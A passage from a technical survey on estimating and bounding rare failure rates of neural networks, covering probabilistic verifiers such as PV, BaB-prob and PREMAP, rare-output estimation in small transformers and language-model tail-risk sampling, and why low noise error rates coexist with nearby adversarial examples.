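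$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a \cdot x_0 + d}{\sigma \lVert a \rVert}\right).$$

The upper line gives an upper bound in the same way. (The lines hold only inside the ball, so a complete bound must also allow for noise that falls outside it.)

When Weng and colleagues allowed 0.01% of noisy inputs to change the output, the certified radius grew by up to 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones, compared with a certificate that allows no changes. They use "confidence level" to mean the share of noisy inputs that must keep the same output, here 99.99%, and the bound involves no random sampling.

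The best line for a worst-case proof can give a loose bound on a probability. In the one-input example, if $x$ is uniform, $y$ exceeds 0.5 with probability 75%. With $\alpha = 1$, the upper line is constant at 1, so the upper bound on this probability is 100%. With $\alpha = 0$, the line rises to 2, which is a worse limit on $y$, but the upper bound on the probability is exactly 75%.

### PV: splitting the inputs

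*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies the branch-and-bound loop to boxes in the input space. Boetius and colleagues presented their tool, PV, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. PV processes many boxes at once and cuts each undecided box in two along a single input. To choose the input, it tries each possible cut with interval arithmetic, which takes little computation, and picks the cut that improves the bounds most.

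Boxes are convenient because their probabilities are easy to compute for many input distributions, including mixtures and Bayesian networks. For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise.

PV can also combine several probabilities. One fairness criterion requires the approval rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. If PV proves that the first rate is between 41% and 44% and the second between 45% and 50%, their ratio is at least 0.82, so the criterion holds and PV can stop.

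Boetius and colleagues prove that PV always reaches an answer unless the quantity lies exactly on the threshold or some inputs with positive probability lie exactly on the boundary. The proof covers only a variant of the cutting rule used in their experiments, one that regularly cuts the longest side instead. They report that the variant performs about as well.

They ran PV on an old desktop computer without a graphics card, using the three ACAS Xu networks for which ProVe_SLR had produced exact rates.

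| Network | PV after 10 s | PV after 1 min | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

These networks have five inputs, so sixty times as much computation should narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.8, the fourth root of 60. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 on the first and last networks, close to the prediction, and by a factor of seven on network 4.9. After an hour, the interval is certain to contain the probability, but it is still wider than the one that a million random samples gave in half a second.

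PV was much faster than earlier tools with proven bounds. On 125 robustness questions about one ACAS Xu network, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, which ran on better hardware. Only two of the network's five inputs varied in these questions. On fairness questions about networks with two or three inputs and at most two hidden units, PV's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV also solved four more of these cases than FairSquare within 15 minutes.

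Boetius and colleagues also built a harder test from US census data, with one to eight input variables and a network of ten hidden units. PV solved the fairness problem for up to seven variables in under 30 minutes, but with eight it passed the one-hour limit. The eight variables have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values. Enumerating them was too slow on the desktop computer, although a modern graphics card could probably run such a small network on all of them within the hour.

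With four variables, PV's running time hardly changed as networks grew to 10,000 hidden units. This may not hold for harder tasks, because the larger networks were no more accurate than the smaller ones and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

### BaB-prob: splitting on hidden units

Conventional verifiers for large networks usually split on the state of a ReLU unit instead of an input. Boetius and colleagues considered this for PV, but the resulting regions are not boxes, and their probabilities take a lot of computation. BaB-prob nevertheless splits on ReLU states.

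At each step, BaB-prob chooses an unstable unit and splits the region into a part where the unit is on and a part where it is off, so the unit is linear in each part. Linear bounds on the output and on the chosen units give lower and upper bounds on each part's contribution to the probability, and adding these up gives bounds on the total. The algorithm then splits the part with the largest gap between its bounds. Once no unstable units remain, the two bounds are equal, so the process must end, though possibly after exponentially many splits.

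Regions with slanted sides can fit the boundary much better than boxes. In the unit square, the output depends on a single linear condition, so such a region would describe the triangle exactly without splitting.

BaB-prob has two rules for choosing which unit to split. The first goes through the layers in order. The second estimates how much each split would improve the output bound, and skips units whose own linear bounds often have opposite signs, which leaves unclear whether the unit is on. The first rule worked better on fully connected image networks, and the second on convolutional ones.

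*BaB-prob* tests whether the correct class beats one randomly chosen class on at least 95% of noisy inputs for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also tests similar questions on networks from a 2025 verification competition. Each question had a 120-second limit on a fast graphics card. The table shows the share of questions solved and the average time per question, including timeouts.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, estimated gain |
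|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% (0.3 s) | 100% (0.3 s) |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 256 | 784 | 17% | 17% | 97% (12 s) | 63% (52 s) |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% (65 s) | 20% (103 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% (7 s) | 83% (23 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% (108 s) | 33% (85 s) |
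| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% (60 s) | 57% (57 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) | 48% (66 s) |

PV is clearly best on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs to split. On the image networks it does no better than PROVEN, which does no splitting and takes less than a fifth of a second. A likely reason is that PV can use a linear bound only if the bound proves the whole box safe or unsafe, while PROVEN computes the probability that the noise falls on the safe side of the bound.

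The noise in these tests is very weak. On MNIST, 99.7% of the noise lies within a distance of 0.02 of the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.0007 per pixel, a sixth of one brightness step.

The comparison also includes a method based on semidefinite programming, which replaces the ReLU units with quadratic constraints and solves one large optimisation problem. It ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and reached the time limit on every ACAS Xu question. Without a time limit, it rejected all 60 toy problems, including 49 in which the network met the threshold.

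### Where sampling re-enters BaB-prob

BaB-prob's regions are polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat sides. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard in general. In the experiments, BaB-prob therefore estimates each probability from 100,000 random samples, so its answer is no longer proven.

The paper attaches a statistical guarantee to the decision instead. Let $\hat P$ be the estimated lower bound on the probability of a safe output, $\eta$ the threshold, $\varepsilon = \hat P - \eta$ the observed margin, and $V$ the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all regions, where $p$ is a region's lower bound. With $N$ samples per region, Bernstein's inequality gives a confidence of

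$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2V + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon}\right).$$

With one region, $\eta = 0.95$ and $N = 100{,}000$, the formula gives a confidence of 98.7% for an estimate of 95.2%, and almost no chance of error for an estimate of 95.5%. *BaB-prob* reports confidence above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the solved cases.

These figures are somewhat too high, because the formula assumes a single check. BaB-prob checks after every round of splitting and stops once the confidence is high enough, so it has the stopping problem described in the section on plain sampling. If each of 500 checks has a 0.01% chance of a wrong answer, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of at least one wrong answer is at most 5%. The calculation also uses estimated values of $p$ instead of the true ones.

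Sampling the network directly would be much simpler. If 180 noisy images all kept their class, the violation rate would be below 5% with 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob draws 100,000 samples for a single region, and running the network on those samples would give an estimate with no error from linear bounds. For the toy problems, the paper uses a sampling tool to find the correct answers. Splitting on hidden units would have a clearer advantage if the region probabilities were computed by exact integration.

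### Probabilistic hulls: samples choose the boxes

Sampling can also guide a verifier without weakening its proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, August 2026) uses samples only to decide where to cut.

The method takes the most probable undecided box, samples points in it and runs the network on them. If both safe and unsafe outputs appear, it mostly keeps points whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, which repeatedly cuts the box along one input so that the outputs within each part are as similar as possible. CROWN checks every resulting box. A misleading sample can lead to poor cuts and waste time, but a box counts towards either bound only after CROWN has proved it safe or unsafe.

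Li and colleagues tested Gaussian inputs on three benchmarks. ProbStar, one of the comparison tools, propagates the input set through a ReLU network piece by piece. The gaps are in percentage points, and the ranges run from the best case to the worst.

| Benchmark | Gap, hulls | Time, hulls | Gap, other tool | Time, other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 9 networks with 6 layers of 50 units | 1.5 to 7.6 | 47 to 386 s | ProbStar: 4.6 to 12.0 | 145 to 747 s |
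| Rocket lander, 9 inputs, 5 layers of 20 | 7.9 to 65.2 | 13 to 34 s | ProbStar: 35.7 to 83.2 | 117 to 225 s |
| ACAS Xu copies with smooth tanh units | 1.4 to 7.8 | 60 to 1,339 s | basic branch and bound: 1.6 to 23.2 | 1,020 to 1,800 s |

The hull method ran on a graphics card and ProbStar on CPU cores, which accounts for part of the difference in time. The gaps between the bounds remain wide because both tools leave very small regions undecided. On ACAS Xu the cutoff was a probability of 0.00001, so a gap of 5 percentage points means at least 5,000 undecided regions. On the hardest rocket-lander case, the interval was 65 percentage points wide, so it barely narrows down the true rate.

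On ACAS Xu, the hull method always proved the better upper bound on the violation rate, while ProbStar proved the better lower bound on eight of the nine networks and tied on the ninth. Since both sets of bounds are valid, an analyst could run both tools and keep the better bound on each side.

Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. Scoring it this way is harsh, because the method has valid bounds at every moment, and PV produced useful ones within a minute on networks of the same design. The basic version always cuts the longest side, whereas PV chooses its cuts more carefully. The hull method's settings also came from a search over 250 combinations on network 1.6, which is one of the nine test networks and has the smallest gap.

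### PREMAP: proven inner and outer approximations

The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that lead to it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes one set that provably lies inside the preimage and another that provably contains it. If the output is a violation, the volume of the inner set divided by that of the whole input region is a lower bound on the violation rate under a uniform input distribution. The outer set gives an upper bound in the same way.

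PREMAP splits the input region into parts and computes linear bounds on each. PV can use a box only if the whole box is safe or unsafe, but PREMAP also keeps the part of a box on the correct side of the linear bound, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates. The result is a set of non-overlapping polytopes. PREMAP adjusts $\alpha$ for each unstable unit to make the inner set as large as possible, which avoids the problem with $\alpha = 1$ in the earlier example.

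Zhang and colleagues use a network that assigns cars to one of four parking lots. To prove that the network sends at least 90% of positions in the first lot to the right place, PREMAP needs an inner set that covers 90% of that lot. It can stop as soon as it finds one, without mapping the rest of the boundary.

In tests by Marzari and colleagues on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 12.8 seconds, while an exact method took an hour and three quarters and produced 131 polytopes. On the formation-flying task, PREMAP reached 78.7% coverage. At that coverage, a true rate of 40% would give a proven lower bound of about 31%.

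The coverage figures themselves come from random samples, because nobody knows the exact volume of the preimage. The inner set is still proven to lie inside it, and only the statement about how much is missing is an estimate. (All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, a matter for "When a proven answer is wrong".)

### Sampling only where the proof is undecided

A verifier can also rule out most of the input space and leave the rest to sampling, as in the method of Mangal and colleagues described in the section on multilevel splitting. Their algorithm estimates how often two nearby inputs give outputs that are too far apart, so it analyses two copies of the network as a single network. The paper reports no experiments.

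The unit square shows how many samples this could save. After three rounds of halving, all the points where the output changes lie in three boxes with a total area of 0.047, and they fill 43% of that area. Estimating this share to within 10% takes about 500 samples, instead of 19,000 for the whole square. With the threshold at 1.98 and a true rate of 0.0002, six rounds confine the changed region to three tiny boxes, and the number of samples falls from 1.9 million to about 1,000. The approach depends on the verifier ruling out most of the space, which is unlikely with thousands of inputs and loose bounds.

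Some newer hybrids use sampling inside the bound calculation, where it does affect the guarantee. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari) estimates the ranges of hidden units from samples instead of proving them. Narrower ranges give tighter linear bounds and faster verification, but the result is correct only with a stated probability, since a rare input can push a unit outside its estimated range.

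*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) starts from a method for inputs whose distribution is only partly known. This method describes each uncertain value by a lower and an upper limit on its cumulative distribution and passes these limits through the network. The paper adds sampling because the guaranteed version of the method gives overly cautious bounds.

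## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a logit for every token that could come next. A 30-token prompt has far too many possible versions to list, and text does not divide neatly into boxes. Researchers have therefore adapted rare-event sampling to these models and also tried to estimate rates from the weights, without samples or proofs.

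### Rare next tokens in small transformers

Much of this work builds on a problem posed by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They choose an input distribution $D$ in which each token is an independent random draw, and ask how often a target token $t$ gets the highest logit:

$$p_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \ne t\bigr],$$

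where $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$. The model always outputs its top token, so all the randomness is in the input. There are eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and fragments of Python code.

The models are transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, though for hexadecimal strings the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

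### Importance sampling over text

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to the input text. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws each token independently, but changes the probabilities at position $i$ from $p_i$ to

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

Here $s_i(x_i)$ is the average gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much token $x_i$ raises that logit. A smaller $T$ makes the shift stronger.

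ITGIS can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token raises it on its own. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead weights whole inputs by $e^{M_t(x)/T}$. It samples them with a random walk that replaces one token at a time and uses the gradient to propose replacements.

Both methods return zero unless they find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but because the outputs look random, we can estimate the probability of that hash as about $2^{-256}$. Wu and Hilton therefore also study methods that don't search for inputs.

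### Quadratic logit decomposition

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works with the model's last activation vector, the 512 numbers from which it computes the logits:

1. Run the model on $n = 65{,}536$ random inputs and record the vectors.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Choose a direction and split each vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
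4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives $n^2$ (about 4.3 billion) synthetic vectors.
5. Report the share of synthetic vectors for which the target has the highest logit.

For each $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the $a$ parts and count how many lie inside it, without listing all the combinations.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables and the target appears when $a + b > 6$, which has probability about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain no such case, but pairing every sampled $a$ with every sampled $b$ gives a million combinations, which contain 11 on average. The gain disappears if $a$ alone determines the output, because recombining creates no new values of $a$. Wu and Hilton choose the direction of the shortest rescaled vector that produces the target, so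 that $a$ has a large share of the influence.

QLD's weak point is that it assumes $a$ and $b$ are independent, although uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If inputs that make $a$ large never make $b$ large, recombining them creates vectors that no input produces, and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton found that much larger samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still performed worse than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limits it.

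### The first results

Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The Gaussian method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

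| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best overall, and MHIS did best on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But a loss of 1.48 is equivalent to every estimate being about a quarter of the true value or about eleven times it.

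These scores also depend on a correction that a real user couldn't make. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first transform each method's outputs with a curve $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$, fitted to the known answers for the other tokens. This turns every zero into a small positive number and removes much of any consistent bias.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models, distributions and reference values, but scored the raw estimates. It also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to the activation vector instead of the text.

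The program starts with 2,000 activation vectors from random inputs. Each vector's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. At each level, the program keeps the top-scoring 40% of vectors, copies them and moves the copies by 900 steps. Because each level keeps 40%, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. Each step runs only the last part of the network, which turns the vector into logits.

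The moves also need a rule for which vectors are plausible. Parulekar and Liu assume that each rescaled coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. The method therefore estimates how often a vector drawn from this assumed distribution would produce the target. Some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any text.

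To compare all the methods, including those that return zero, they introduce a family of losses,

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, tenfold errors in either direction give a loss of about 3. A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The table gives the averages for the models with one, two and four layers.

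| Method | Symmetric loss ($\alpha = 1.5$) | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Activation-space splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

### Zeros, overestimates and a reversed ranking

The two importance-sampling methods do worst here because they often find no input that produces the target, and so estimate its probability as zero. The loss for a zero estimate depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. At Parulekar and Liu's setting for the symmetric loss, it is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion token and about 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 token. The large average losses show that these methods often fail to find the target, but not how accurate they are when they do find it.

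QLD rarely returns zero but overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. On the one-layer model, its average symmetric loss for tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times in the reference sample is the same as if it had overestimated each token's probability 5,000-fold. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, the figure is about 80-fold.

Splitting has less bias, but some of its estimates are far too low. It beats QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution under the symmetric loss, but QLD wins all 24 when the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. The size of QLD's lead under this second loss may come from very few tokens. Hexadecimal strings account for over 90% of splitting's average loss of 20,500 on the two-layer model, and a single estimate near zero could produce that much. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is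 worse. QLD's overestimates might be preferable in an audit for catastrophic failures, though a 5,000-fold overestimate would make many harmless outputs look alarming.

The severe underestimates probably come from the assumed distribution. In a test on 12 hexadecimal-string targets, a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of them. The Student-t distribution used in the main experiments gave estimates that low for one target, and a version with even heavier tails did so for none. Repeating the estimation does little to reveal such errors, because every run uses the same wrong distribution and the estimates differ much less from each other than from the true values.

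All these raw estimates are poor in absolute terms. Guessing one in ten million for every target would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so its symmetric loss could not exceed 16.2 on any token, and every average in the middle column of the table is higher than that. The guess relies on knowing the benchmark's range, which a user with a new model would not know. Still, the comparison shows that these methods are far from giving reliable probabilities without calibration.

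### Noise in the reference values and the cost of splitting

The reference values are also estimates. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its estimate has a relative standard error of 48%. Selecting the targets adds a bias, because a slightly rarer token enters the benchmark if it happens to appear often enough. Both effects are small compared with 1,000-fold errors, but they matter when two methods are close. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model under the symmetric loss. Splitting has its largest advantage on the rarer tokens, while QLD is better for the most common ones on the two larger models.

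Splitting also uses far more computation than the other methods. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per target, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Measured in arithmetic operations, it used about 116 times as many as ITGIS, enough for some 7.6 million plain samples. For 256 targets, the total would pay for nearly two billion plain samples, almost half the number behind the reference values, and a plain sample measures every token at once. Splitting is therefore more attractive for a few chosen targets than for a whole list. (In running time, its disadvantage is smaller.)

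### Cumulant propagation

No paper discussed in this section computes an exact rate for a transformer or proves bounds on that rate. Checking every input is impossible, since even 100 possible tokens at each of 33 positions give $10^{66}$ inputs. To prove an upper bound near one in a billion, a verifier would have to decide all but about a billionth of the input distribution. Even on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, PV's bounds were far wider than a billionth after an hour.

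A third approach is to calculate an approximate answer from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the distribution of activations through the network.

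The first-order cumulants of a set of random numbers are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. Multiplying the numbers by a weight matrix $W$ changes their cumulants in a simple way. The mean vector $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.

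ReLU units are harder because their output isn't normal even when their input is. If the input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has a mean of about $0.40\sigma$ and a variance of about $0.34\sigma^2$. The algorithm approximates the new cumulants with a series and keeps only those up to a chosen order $K$. In a wide network, different units are nearly uncorrelated, so the omitted terms that link them are small. Terms that involve the same unit several times don't shrink with width, so the algorithm handles them separately. Without this step, the error stays roughly constant as width grows.

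Wu and colleagues prove that for width $n$ and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the best version takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, as in a network before training.
- The inputs are independent standard normal numbers.
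- The number of layers is fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the experiments use ReLU.

The guarantee covers the average error over random networks, so it says little about any particular one.

At width 256 and with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The savings in time are smaller because the current code spends most of its running time on operations that barely affect the operation count.

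Wu and colleagues also estimated how often a final value exceeds 3 in random networks with four hidden layers. At probabilities near two in a million, their method had a relative error below 30% using about as many operations as 5,695 plain samples. Plain sampling would need over six million samples to match that error. Their method also doesn't require finding an example of the rare event. But it doesn't account for the structure that training gives the weights, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem.

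### Random inputs and random decoding

Deployed language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A harmful answer can be rare because few prompts lead to it or because a given prompt leads to it only occasionally. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others, while a second model gives a harmful answer to every prompt once in 10,000 tries. Their overall rates are equal, but only with the second model can repeating a prompt that got a harmless answer produce a harmful one.

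*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and measures how randomly sampled answers vary. An automated judge assessed answers to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

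To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They sample answers from this version and apply the usual importance weights.

These weights can become extreme in long answers, because small differences in probability multiply. A 5% difference per token grows to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models' probabilities, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens.

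Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method generally matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples. This supports the method for rates down to roughly one in 10,000, but not for the much smaller values it also returns. For a request about belittling people because of their gender, the method estimated a rate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for the model Phi-4. Ten thousand answers without a harmful one would show only that the rate is below about 0.0003. The estimate is also likely too low if the unsafe version seldom writes the harmful answers the original model would give.

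Rewording the request changed the rate a great deal. The most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings had an estimated rate of 0.0015. Angell and colleagues then used the rates for 30% of all the rewordings to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the rates for new requests would be a harder test.

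Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) also fix the prompt, but use a form of splitting that needs no unsafe model. They pause generation at intervals, group the partial answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, and copy or discard answers within each group while keeping the group's total weight the same. If 2 of 100 partial answers look risky, the program might continue with 50 answers in each group. Each risky answer then has a weight of 0.0004, and each other answer has a weight of 0.0196. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

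Copies need no extra moves, because their later tokens differ by chance. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. But poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, and as with ordinary splitting, an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most runs.

Other work varies the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to concentrate on benchmark questions that a model is likely to get wrong. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% at error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

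Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to random prompts and need only the model's responses. Their tool, RareTrap, turns a vector of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens by picking tokens from a second language model's vocabulary. Small changes to the vector provide the steps that splitting needs. The tool estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, generates at least 20,000 tokens in response to about one such prompt in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the rate was 1.3%, after 1,900 evaluations. That many plain samples would have contained about 25 such responses, so splitting added little there. (Both models pick tokens at random, so these rates combine the two kinds of randomness.)

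The rates depend strongly on how RareTrap builds the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of those built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a comparison of models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

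## When sampling gives misleading answers

A sampling result can mislead because it is inaccurate, or because it accurately measures something other than what the reader wants to know.

The splitting test by Tit and colleagues gave wrong estimates for nine unsafe ACAS Xu cases and passed them as safe. Importance sampling is also wrong when it estimates the probability of a rare language-model output as zero. Better samplers or longer runs can correct such errors.

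*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of the other kind of failure. Its ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR-10 kept its class on 97.2% of uniformly random perturbations with an $L_\infty$ radius of 16/255, and ten repeated runs differed by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. At the same radius, AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, changed the class of every image. Both results are correct. More samples would make the 97.2% more precise but would not show how the network performs against an attacker.

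### Low density with a near boundary

A small calculation explains how both results can hold. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of an image, and suppose that the boundary with the other class is flat and lies at distance $d$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many colour values the image has. The output therefore changes with probability

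$$p = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

An error rate of 0.001 puts the boundary $3.09\sigma$ from the input. The whole noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ colour values, or $388\sigma$ for an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. The nearest error is thus about 126 times closer to the input than a typical noisy copy is.

Random noise rarely crosses the boundary because it runs almost parallel to the boundary. A noise vector of typical length would cross if it tilted about half a degree towards the boundary, but 999 in 1,000 tilt less than that. An attacker who can compute the network's gradient moves straight towards the boundary. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the attacker's change has a length of 0.062, which is about a twenty-fifth of one brightness step per colour value when spread evenly over the image.

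| Noisy copies that change class | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1.28\sigma$ | 303 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.09\sigma$ | 126 |
| 1 in a million | $4.75\sigma$ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.00\sigma$ | 65 |
| 1 in a trillion | $7.03\sigma$ | 55 |

Making errors a million times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, less than doubles the distance from the input to the nearest error. An error can therefore be very close to the input even when the sampled error rate is very low.

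The formula for $d$ is the same as the radius formula for randomized smoothing, but it gives the distance for the original network only if the boundary is flat.

### How flat real boundaries are

Researchers worked out the theory for linear classifiers before anyone tested it widely on deep networks. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates at least 15 times more random noise than adversarial noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the theory to decision boundaries with limited curvature.

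Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared noise errors with attack distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the $2.33\sigma$ that a flat boundary would give. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the noise errors.

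The error rate for one wrong class is a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind. In one ImageNet case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31 away. An attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri" (a lemur). If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it.

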